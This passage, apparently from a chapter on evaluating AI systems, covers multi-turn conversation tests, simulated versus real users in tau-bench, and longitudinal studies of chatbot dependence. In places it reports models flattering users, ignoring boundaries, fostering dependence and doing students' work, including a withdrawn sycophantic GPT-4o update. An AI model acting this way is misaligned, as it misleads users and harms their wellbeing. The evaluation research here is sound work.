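That conclusion depends partly on the metric. Four of the six tasks are pass/fail, so every run scores 0 or 100. If a model goes from solving a problem in all ten runs to solving it in three, its average falls from 100 to 30, but its aptitude, measured as the 90th percentile, is still 100. Since high aptitude on these tasks means only that the model sometimes succeeds, the average is a better guide for a user who asks once.

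Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, barely helps when instructions arrive in pieces. At temperature zero, GPT-4o's unreliability on full instructions fell from 17.8 to 2.8. With instructions in pieces it stayed at about 30, even when the simulator's temperature was also zero, because a small difference in an early reply can change everything that follows.

Laban and colleagues attribute the failures to models that answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own wrong answers. The best evidence comes from conversations in which the simulated user ends by repeating every piece of information in one message. On four tasks, this raised GPT-4o's average score from 59.1% to 76.6%, but the model scored 90.9% when it received the same list in a new conversation. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier exchange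 must have caused most of the remaining 14-point gap. This supports the researchers' advice to start a new chat when a conversation has gone wrong.

### Confused models or passive users

Liu, Zhu and colleagues replied in February 2026 with *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, which attributes the problem to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them. They argue that training for helpfulness encourages models to guess what an average user would want instead of asking repeatedly. They also consider the simulated users unrealistically passive. A person given the answer "three hours" might object that Jay's snowballs melt, but the simulator just reveals its next piece of information, and the model may take the lack of objection as agreement.

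Their remedy is a mediator, another model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the assistant sees it. The mediator follows rules that a language model derived from a few earlier failures. These are the average scores on four pass/fail tasks:

| Model | Full instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
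| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper gives 92.7 for GPT-5.2 on full instructions, but its four task scores average 91.1.) Liu and colleagues revealed the pieces in a logical order, so a confusing sequence can't explain the drop.

The mediator clearly helps, but its success undercuts part of their theory. They argue that bigger models and better training can't close the gap because users leave out information that no model could recover. But in this test, the simulated user has revealed everything by the end, and the mediator works from that same conversation. One of the mediator's learned rules is to ignore the assistant's replies, which fits the explanation that models are misled by their own earlier answers. *Found in Conversation* (2026) also reports that training made the gap "largely closeable" in models that included small versions of Llama. Training on this kind of conversation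 may not help as much with real users, but the finding contradicts the claim that training can't close the gap.

The objection about passive users is more plausible, but Liu and colleagues tested neither people nor a simulator that objects. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than simulated ones, because people may never supply all the details or give up in frustration. An evaluator could test the effect of passivity by telling the simulator to object whenever a reply contradicts a detail the simulator hasn't yet revealed, then measuring how much of the drop remains.

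### Results on newer models

The most recent models with published scores on the sharded test appear to be GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, both from 2025, so we don't know how much performance models released in 2026 lose on it. Other tests show that these newer models still have trouble with long conversations. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an outdated price after a user had revised it several times. Grok 4.5 recalled that a user had a cat and that lilies are toxic to cats, but recommended other flowers that are also toxic to them.

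The sharded test would miss the mistake about the price because its simulated users add information but never change their minds. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) studies users who do, and finds that frontier models sometimes act as if a request still applies after it has lapsed.

Another approach is to replay real conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) gave 16 models real conversations up to one of the user's messages and used an LLM judge to check their next replies for undesirable behaviour such as flattery. GPT-6 Astra failed 24.0% of the checks, the second-lowest rate. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked sixth on opening messages but 14th on whole conversations, so single-turn results can still be misleading for recent models. Replay preserves how people really write, but the user's next message was a response to the original reply, so replay can't show whether a better reply would have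 changed the conversation.

### A tau-bench test from start to finish

Tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark from 2024, gives the simulator more freedom. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. One of the retail tasks appears in a study of simulated users by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, and a test based on it runs as follows:

1. The simulator receives a goal that the agent can't see. It wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no clicky keyboard is also full-size and backlit, it wants to exchange only the thermostat.
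2. The simulator contacts the agent and answers its questions in its own words.
3. The agent follows the shop's written policy and uses software tools to look up the order, find replacements and change the database.
4. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the one correct outcome. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts that the customer had asked for. The agent gets a reward of 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise.

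If the shop's only clicky keyboard has no backlight, the correct database shows an exchange for the thermostat alone. An agent that exchanges both items scores 0 however pleasant it was, even if the simulator failed to mention the backlight. Some failures therefore come from errors in the simulated user.

### Comparing 31 simulators with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how realistic such simulators are by comparing 31 language models with 451 people in the United States. The people and the models played the same customers, and the agent was always GPT-5.2. Three people did each of the 165 tasks, giving 495 human conversations. Afterwards, the people and most of the models filled in a survey about the agent.

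The researchers summarise each simulator's realism in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, the average of six components. Four of them compare behaviour: communication style, the amount of information per message, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each of these is the average of several measures, scored with the formula

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is the simulator's value and H is the value for people. Suppose people push back in 30% of their turns, for example by writing "are you sure?", and the simulator does so in 10%. The score for pushing back is 100 × 2 × 10 / (10 + 30) = 50. Pushing back is one of five measures of clarification. If the other four each scored 80, the clarification component would be 74.

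The fifth component compares how often the agent succeeds with the simulator and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks with the simulator and 80% with people, and on 60% of the hard tasks with the simulator and 40% with people. The average error is 15 points, so the component is 85. The sixth component compares survey ratings of the agent in a similar way.

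DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, with an index of 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared different groups of participants with each other.

| Component | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information per message | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reactions to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
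| Survey ratings | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **76.0** | **92.7** |

Style and survey ratings account for about two thirds of the gap. The style component includes politeness and the use of dashes, which may not affect whether the agent completes the task. On the agent's success rate, DeepSeek-V3.1 comes within four points of people. The success-rate component is therefore more useful than the overall index to an evaluator who needs only a success rate.

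The formula also heavily penalises small differences in rare behaviour. In a test on 50 of the tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of turns and GPT-5-mini never did, a gap of less than one percentage point that gives a score of 0. GPT-5-mini was polite in 44% of turns and people in 11%, a gap of 33 points that gives a higher score of 40.

### How simulated customers make the task easier

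The differences are clearer in the raw rates than in the index. People used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%. In one task, the user plays a customer who wants to return an air purifier. The human participant gave a name and postcode, got an authentication error and needed eight turns. GPT-4o wrote full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number and finished in three turns.

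GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people, but did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent. A company that reported 77.8% to customers would overstate the agent's success rate with people by about 14 points.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily simulate users more realistically. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an index of 74.7, and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had 61.7. Telling a model to behave more like a person doesn't reliably help either. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

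The human data have weaknesses too. Participants were acting out someone else's problem, and an LLM judge screened their conversations for quality. The researchers checked the judge on 51 conversations and found that it had rejected six of the 40 they considered good. If it tended to reject blunt or careless participants, the remaining conversations would be tidier than real ones, and the true gap between simulators and customers would be larger than the measured one.

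### What the pass-or-fail reward misses

The study also compared tau-bench's reward with participants' judgements. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that received a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that received a reward of 1. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance were almost the same whether the reward was 0 or 1.

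Zhou and colleagues conclude that the reward doesn't capture the quality that users perceive. This is well supported, but participants can still be wrong about whether the agent completed the task. Someone could easily be satisfied without noticing that the agent had refunded the wrong card. The database check would catch that mistake, but it can reject an acceptable solution that the benchmark's designers didn't foresee. Other researchers have also found faulty tasks and rewards in this version of tau-bench. An evaluator should report both measures and read the conversations in which they disagree.

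Having the simulator fill in the survey doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a scale with only three options. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, so lowering all its ratings by a fixed amount wouldn't correct them.

### Errors in both directions, and between dialects

Seshadri and colleagues published a similar comparison two months earlier, in January 2026. They used GPT-4o as both agent and simulator and ran each retail task five times. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five, and gave them to participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

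With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 50% for the simulator. The simulator underestimated the agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. The agent's success rate with people was 30.8% on tasks where it always failed with the simulator, and 39.0% on tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator.

The underestimate on the hardest tasks arises partly because the researchers used the same five runs to group the tasks and to measure the simulator's success. A task in the 0% group has no simulated successes by definition, so any success with a person counts as underestimation. If the agent would complete a task 30% of the time in the long run, it still has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing five times in a row, which would put the task in that group. Running the simulator again after grouping the tasks would remove this bias. The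 grouping doesn't determine the direction of the error at the 60% level in the same way, but the overestimate there is based on only three tasks.

Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by their average success across all the simulators, which greatly reduces this problem. They also used a newer agent and all 165 tasks, and they included airline customers as well as retail ones. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the average success rate in *Lost in Simulation* was also higher with the simulator than with US participants.

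The other main finding concerns dialect. Seshadri and colleagues recruited white Americans who mostly speak Standard American English and Black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English. The calibration error is the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, so a lower error means the simulator was a better stand-in for people.

| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
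|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India (aged 18 to 34) | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya (aged 18 to 34) | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria (aged 18 to 34) | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference in success rates between the two US groups was statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points, but that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were not significant. Because the US groups differed in race as well as dialect, the study can't establish that wording alone caused the gap. Its results still show that an average success rate can hide much worse results for one group.

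A simulator can also mislead developers about what to fix. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures, but only 24.5% of those with people. People more often caused the failure themselves, for example by misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and neglect how it handles confused customers.

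The choice of simulator affects the score. On the full set of retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Scores obtained with different simulators are therefore not comparable, and a benchmark should specify the simulator's exact version and instructions.

### Training a simulator on real conversations

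Training a simulator on real conversations might make it realistic if instructions can't. Chang and colleagues ran a trial in which people answered exam questions with a chatbot, then trained GPT-4o to imitate the participants. The simulator receives the exam question and writes an opening message. After each reply, it either writes another message or gives its final answer. A real conversation with three user messages supplies four training examples, one for each message and one for the final answer.

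They trained the simulator on conversations about 237 questions and tested it on the other 159. The table shows how well each method predicted the accuracy of real users on the new questions:

| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o as chatbot | Average error | Correlation, Llama as chatbot | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, free-form replies | 0.49 | 20 points | 0.61 | 20 points |
| Simulator before training | 0.41 | 19 points | 0.39 | 23 points |
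| Simulator after training | 0.63 | 15 points | 0.65 | 17 points |

Training clearly improved the simulator, which had previously made too few human mistakes. But before training, its results correlated less well with real users' accuracy than results from the chatbot alone, so adding a simulated user doesn't automatically make a test more realistic. For Llama, even the trained simulator raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65.

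The training conversations also came from the same two chatbots that the researchers used in the test. Evaluators usually want to predict how people will do with a new system, and this experiment doesn't show whether the simulator can do that. A fairer test would be to train the simulator on conversations with one chatbot and use it to predict users' results with another.

Zhou and colleagues included four models that other researchers had trained to behave like users or people. Their indexes ranged from 46.9 to 67.2, below those of the best general-purpose models. These four models were small and had trouble following complicated instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that training is useless. But it suggests that a simulator trained on one kind of conversation needs to be checked against people again before an evaluator uses it on another.

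### Which conclusions need people

Simulation is enough when the claim is about the system rather than its users. The sharded test can show that GPT-4.1 does worse when the same facts arrive in pieces, because only the timing and wording change. Simulators are also good at finding faults. If an agent cancels the wrong flight after a clear request, it has made a mistake whether a person or a simulator wrote the request. A company can rerun the same simulated conversations after every update to check whether anything has broken.

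Using simulators to choose between two agents is riskier, because a simulator can favour one of them. A simulator that raises every agent's score by ten points doesn't change the ranking, but one that provides every detail unprompted favours agents that never ask questions. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. This is sensible, but in both tau-bench studies people used only one agent, so neither shows whether simulators rank agents as people would.

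Suppose agent A succeeds in 80% of conversations with simulated users, and agent B, which asks more questions, succeeds in 76%. Real people leave details out, so with them A might succeed in 60% and B in 70%. If 200 different people tried each agent, the margin of error on that ten-point difference would be about nine points, just small enough to detect the reversal. The test with people can be smaller than the simulation, but a few dozen conversations would not be enough.

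Claims about how many customers will succeed, how satisfied they will be or which groups will have trouble need data from those customers. Agreement among several simulators cannot replace that data, because simulators tend to be cooperative in the same ways. For the medicines app, a simulated patient who conceals a kidney problem can reveal whether the app asks about it, but only tests with real patients can show whether they understand the question and know the answer.

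## Measuring effects and intent over weeks and months

A trial or a simulated conversation usually ends within an hour, but people may consult a medicines app for years. Over that time they can change in ways that no single conversation would reveal.

Users may start to rely on the app and accept answers they would once have checked. They may lose skill and do worse without the app than before they had it. If the system talks like a friend, they may become emotionally dependent on it and feel distress when they can't use it. People may also ask for things now that they don't endorse later. Someone who always tells the app to skip the explanation gets what they want each time, but may regret after a year that they don't understand their own tablets.

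An evaluator can estimate that gap by showing users a sample of their old requests and asking whether they would want the same response today. If the app followed a user's instructions in 95 of 100 exchanges, but the user still endorses only 70 of those 95 responses, it served the user's considered wishes less well than it followed instructions. The later judgement can be wrong too, because people get used to things that harm them, so the evaluator should also test what users can still do for themselves.

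### Interaction harms

Ibrahim and colleagues call harms that develop through repeated exchanges "interaction harms". Small effects can add up. One slightly biased answer about a job applicant does little damage, but a manager who gets such answers about every applicant may hire different people. Some behaviour, such as a model expressing human-like desires, may appear only after several turns.

Their main objection to existing tests concerns construct validity. An evaluator can identify toxic text by reading it, but can't tell by reading a manipulative sentence whether it changed anyone's decision. They therefore want evaluators to trace how a property of the model affects its behaviour, and how that behaviour affects the person.

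The evaluator first chooses a scenario, based on why people use the system and how they divide the work with it. Handing over a whole task carries different risks from chatting without a goal. The evaluator then chooses which effects to measure, which can be beliefs and feelings, actions, or the quality of what the person and the system produce. Finally, the evaluator decides how to involve people. Controlled experiments can establish causes but are artificial and expensive. Chat logs record real behaviour on a huge scale, but companies rarely share them and it is hard to infer causes from them. Simulations suit situations that would be unethical to create for real users.

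Ibrahim and colleagues argue that static tests "fundamentally cannot" address these harms. That is slightly too strong by their own account, because they also say that once an experiment has linked a behaviour to an effect on people, researchers can check for that behaviour with a static test, which takes less work. Researchers would then need to run the experiment only once for each link rather than for every model, provided that the link holds for new models and users.

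### Setting up a longitudinal study

A longitudinal study measures the same people several times. For the medicines app, it could run for six months as follows:

1. **Baseline:** test everyone before they first open the app. A baseline taken after a month of use would already include some of the effect.
2. **Comparison group:** give the app to a random half and promise it to the others after six months. Without this group, the evaluator can't separate the app's effect from a change in the season or in the news about a drug.
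3. **Repeated measures:** test both groups every month with new questions of equal difficulty. Two measurements show that something changed, but more are necessary to see whether heavier use came before or after the change.
4. **Tests without the system:** have the app's users answer some questions alone.
5. **Dropout:** keep surveying people who stop using the app, and record who leaves the study and why.

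Suppose the results are these:

| Correct decisions | Start | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| App group, using the app | 75% | 80% |
| App group, without the app | 60% | 52% |
| Comparison group, without the app | 60% | 61% |

The app's users score five points higher with it than they did at the start, so a study that tested them only with the app would report a success. Without the app they score eight points lower than at the start, while the comparison group has gained one point, so the estimated loss of skill is nine points. How much that matters depends on how often people have to work without the app, and on whether they need the lost skill to notice its mistakes.

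### How dropout can reverse a result

Suppose the study starts with 100 people in each group, and the outcome is a score out of 100 on a test taken without the app. In the app group, the 60 light users average 70 points and the 40 heavy users average 40 points. The whole group's average is (60 × 70 + 40 × 40) / 100 = 58. The comparison group averages 62, so the app has lowered the average score by four points.

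If 30 of the heavy users never take the final test, the remaining 70 people average (60 × 70 + 10 × 40) / 70 = 65.7. The app now appears to raise scores by almost four points. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the app affected who stayed.

The evaluator can calculate how low the missing scores would have to be to overturn the result. For the app group to average 62, the missing 30 people would have to average (6,200 − 4,600) / 30, or about 53. The ten heavy users who did return averaged only 40, so the apparent benefit is not credible. Readers learn more from this break-even score, which takes one line of arithmetic, than from the dropout rate alone.

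### Four weeks of daily chatbot use

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. Each condition combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice).

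Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (compulsive) use. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to the chatbot, because the study had no group without one. The researchers acknowledge this and mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

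The random assignment does support comparisons between conditions. At equal daily use, people who used either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. On a scale from 1 to 5, dependence was an estimated 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice and 0.11 points lower with the engaging one. Assigning people personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than letting them choose the topic.

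The condition "at equal daily use" matters because people spent 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text, and people who spent longer tended to have worse results on all four measures. If the voice itself encourages longer use, adjusting for time removes part of the voice's effect. A company deciding whether to offer the voice also needs the unadjusted comparison, because its customers will choose how long to use it.

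The link between heavy use and poor outcomes is also only a correlation. People chose how long to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. An evaluator could test this by randomly assigning people different daily limits on chatbot use.

The study is likely to miss dependence for two reasons. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, when it averaged 1.45, so the baseline includes any dependence that developed in the first few days. Average use was also only 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum, and 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, so the results apply mainly to people who chat briefly because a study requires it.

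### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed people who had chosen such a chatbot for themselves. It surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots.

People who used the site intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and by then more of their use was for companionship. Those with heavier use at follow-up reported lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for well-being at the start. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically explained most of the association. The effects were small. For example, the indirect association between early intensity and later well-being, through continued use, was −0.03 standard deviations.

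Zhang and colleagues interpret this as support for social displacement, the idea that time with a chatbot replaces time with people. That is possible, but they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as the chatbot use that may have reduced it. The data would look the same if people used the site more because their friends had moved away. Everyone had also used the site for at least a month before the first survey, and there was no comparison group.

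Dropout was 63%. Most of it had little to do with refusal, since about 700 of the 743 missing people were no longer active on Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them. But users with an initial intensity one standard deviation higher had about 37% lower odds of returning, and people with higher well-being were also less likely to return.

To correct for this, the researchers used a method named after the economist James Heckman. It uses each person's answers to the first survey to estimate their chance of returning, then adds a term based on that chance to the main analysis. The correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but not the outcome. The number of tasks a person had completed on Prolific could be such a variable, since it strongly predicted returning. It is an imperfect choice, because people who spend many hours on paid surveys may also see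 less of their friends. The correction makes the findings more credible but can't rule out differences that the first survey didn't measure.

### ImpactBench: effects on people without the people

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) is meant to cover the same concerns quickly enough to evaluate new models. It turns criteria from 26 benchmarks into 809 metrics. Of these, 460 describe helpful behaviour, such as asking a student guiding questions, and 349 describe harmful behaviour, such as claiming to understand the user better than their family does.

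Each metric has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. That makes 4,854 conversations per model, or 48,540 for the ten models in the study. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user for up to six turns, pressing, objecting or changing tactics to provoke a failure. GPT-5.6 Luna then judges whether the behaviour occurred in the conversation.

The models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of conversations but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. Learning was the weakest area on both measures (45.9% and 16.3%). In one conversation, a simulated student asked for a thesis statement and an outline for a psychology paper, and Claude Sonnet 5 eventually supplied the whole essay "ready to paste in".

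The ranking depends partly on how one combines the metrics. If every conversation counts equally, a benchmark with many metrics has more influence. One source, a Stanford list of harms, supplies 109 of the 349 harm metrics, or 31%. If each benchmark counts equally, its share falls to 4%. These are the top five models by how often they avoided harmful behaviour:

| Model | Conversations count equally | Benchmarks count equally |
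|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% (5th) | 55.9% (5th) |

Luna and Sonnet swap places, but less than a point separates second place from fourth when the weights are equal. The order on helpful behaviour doesn't change. The weighting therefore matters for choosing between models with similar scores, but hardly matters for telling strong models from weak ones. A buyer with a particular use in mind should look at the relevant metrics instead of either average, since GLM-5.2 came ninth overall on helpful behaviour but first on support for creative work.

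Results for single metrics also need caution, because each rests on 30 conversations per age group across all ten models. The models offered teenagers small steps to try for themselves 26.7 percentage points less often than they did adults, a difference of eight conversations. They encouraged teenagers to reflect ten points less often, a difference of three conversations.

Some of the models that ImpactBench compares also helped to run it. Luna judged the conversations and Sonnet played the user, which raises the usual concern that models may favour their own outputs. When Luna judged the same 240 conversations three times, it gave the same verdict every time in only 82.5% of them. It agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of cases. On the four metrics that several experts reviewed, however, two experts agreed with each other only 44% to 73% of the time, so part of the disagreement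 is about what counts as harm.

### From simulated behaviour to effects on people

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues state that they measure behaviour, not its effects. A high score is evidence of a benefit to people only if the model behaves the same way with real users and that behaviour changes their lives in the expected direction.

The simulations are deliberately harsh, so their failure rates don't estimate how often these failures happen in ordinary use. In one conversation, the simulated user wanted help with a job offer. GPT-5.6 Terra suggested ways to weigh the options until the frustrated user demanded a definite answer, and then it wrote "Turn down this offer." Many real users would have stopped before that point. Some of those who continued might have welcomed a clear opinion and then ignored it.

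It is even less certain that better behaviour leads to better outcomes. Fang and colleagues also used automatic classifiers to rate the chatbot's messages. The text chatbot was empathetic in 47% of its messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. It ignored the user's boundaries in 3% of messages, compared with 14% for the engaging voice, and it reminded people of the value of human relationships most often. A benchmark for kind and respectful behaviour would have ranked text first, yet at equal use, text users ended up lonelier and more dependent.

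This shows that a ranking by behaviour can be the reverse of a ranking by outcome, even when both come from the same conversations. It isn't evidence that empathy does harm, because voice and text differ in many other ways.

An evaluator can test a particular link by changing one behaviour at a time. For example, two random groups could use the same model, with instructions that differ only in whether it regularly invites the user to come back. If the group receiving invitations became more dependent than the other over three months, the metric for such invitations would have predictive validity for similar people, and ImpactBench could then check new models for this behaviour in an afternoon. Nobody will run 809 such experiments, so it would make sense to begin with behaviour that is common and that experts disagree about. Inviting further conversation is a good candidate, since the ten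 models avoided it in only one of 60 conversations, and a patient using a medicines app may need an invitation to report back after a blood test.

### CURATe: applying what the user said earlier

To keep serving what a person wants, a system must also remember what they have said and use it when it is relevant. CURATe, one of the benchmarks Vishwarupe and colleagues audited, tests this with facts that affect the user's safety.

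Early in the conversation, the simulated user mentions a fact that affects their safety, such as a severe nut allergy. After the conversation moves to other subjects, the user asks a question whose answer depends on that fact, such as whether to try a particular Thai dish, but doesn't mention the allergy again. A reply fails if it recommends the dish without mentioning the allergy. Harder versions add other people whose wishes conflict with the user's safety, such as a friend who would love them to try the dish.

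This design separates remembering a fact from applying it. A model can mention a user's nut allergy when asked what they can't eat and still recommend the peanut sauce, just as Grok 4.5 recalled a user's cat and then suggested flowers that are toxic to cats. Evaluators have to check the recommendation to see whether the memory helps the user.

CURATe does all this within one conversation, so it can't test memory across months, when facts also go out of date. An evaluator could extend it by having a user of the medicines app report taking a potassium supplement in week 1, report stopping it in week 6 and ask about a new drug in week 10. A system that warns about the supplement in week 10 has retained the first report but failed to update it. The evaluator should score retention and updating separately, because a system that never forgot anything would do perfectly on retention and badly on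 updating.

### Activity and outcomes in the field

Field data come from people doing their own work with their own tools, so they are more realistic than trial data, but it is difficult to choose what to count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

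If both figures applied to the same programmers, activity would have grown to 2.8 times its old level and releases to 1.3 times, so each release would involve more than twice as much activity. Testing, review and decisions about what to build may not have sped up along with coding. Some of the extra activity may also have gone into quality or into projects not yet released, so it wasn't necessarily wasted. But a company that measured only activity would overestimate the gain several times over.

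Even downloads don't show whether the software helped anyone. For the medicines app, the number of questions people ask measures activity, the number of prescription errors they catch is closer to an outcome, and fewer hospital admissions would be better evidence still. Measures further along this chain matter more, but changes in them are harder to attribute to the app.

### Evaluating teams within organisations

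At work, many of the delays between activity and outcome arise between people. Angela Aristidou, a management scholar at University College London, proposes evaluating human-AI teams inside the organisations where they work, instead of comparing an AI with one person on an isolated task (*AI benchmarks are broken. Here's what we need instead*, MIT Technology Review, 31 March 2026).

A hospital pharmacy that answers patients' questions might spend ten minutes drafting each answer, three checking it and two on follow-up calls. With an AI model, drafting might take two minutes, but checking would take eight because the drafts are longer, and follow-up calls would take five because patients find the answers confusing. A test of drafting alone would show an 80% time saving, even though the team still spends 15 minutes on each question.

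Di Berardino (2026), in *When humans and agents form a collective*, likewise argues that giving the AI some property doesn't establish that the team has it. Even if the pharmacy's model has a memory of every past case, the staff may not know where to find things out. The evaluator has to observe whether people consult the memory and whether their answers improve. Di Berardino also suggests measuring a team's general ability across varied tasks and tracking it as staff and software change, without assuming that it will rise. The framework is theoretical and comes with no data, so it's still unknown whether human-AI teams have such a general ability.

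Evaluating teams also takes a lot of people. Colleagues influence each other, so the evaluator has to assign whole teams to use the system or not. With 12 people per team and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' results, the design effect from the chapter on trials is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1, so 240 staff in 20 teams provide about as much information as 114 unconnected people. A hospital that plans to introduce a system anyway can evaluate it with less extra effort by introducing it one team at a time in random order, so the teams still waiting serve as the comparison group.

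The results may not transfer to a hospital with different rules or staffing, so these evaluations are more useful for deciding whether to keep a system than for ranking models for everyone.

### Privacy, cost and models that change mid-study

More realistic measurement gives participants less privacy. To know what people said to a companion chatbot, researchers must read some of their most personal conversations. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by using surveys and collecting no identifying information, but they then depended on people's memories of their own use. They also relied on Prolific to contact participants, so they lost anyone who left the site. A reasonable compromise is to have the participant's device report how long and how often they use the chatbot, without the text, and to ask for separate permission to read a few conversations.

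Money is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues paid participants $4 for the first survey and $10 for the second, a total of about $9,100 for the year-long study. Paying more for the follow-up would be a cheap way to retain more participants. Studies of professionals or whole organisations cost far more, mainly because of the working time they take up.

The hardest problem is that the system can change during the study. Zhang and colleagues collected data from September 2024 to May 2026 and could not find out whether Character.AI had altered its models or rules in that time. Even a four-week study can soon be out of date. A month after Fang and colleagues' paper appeared, OpenAI released and then withdrew the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, so the chatbot briefly behaved quite differently under the same product name.

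It is usually better to let the system change during the study, record the date of every update, and have participants start in different months than to ask the company to freeze the version they use. Freezing it would withhold safety fixes from participants, and the results would apply only to a product that nobody else has. If dependence rises in people's third month of use, whenever they started, long use is the more likely cause, but if it rises for everyone in May, an update probably caused it.

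Long studies should also concentrate on features that outlast any one model, such as memory, voice, reminders to return and how readily a system does the user's work for them, because a finding that one model is two points better than another for well-being would be out of date before anyone could act on it. If a study found that reminders increase dependence, that could still be useful after the model studied is obsolete, though someone would have to check it on a newer one.
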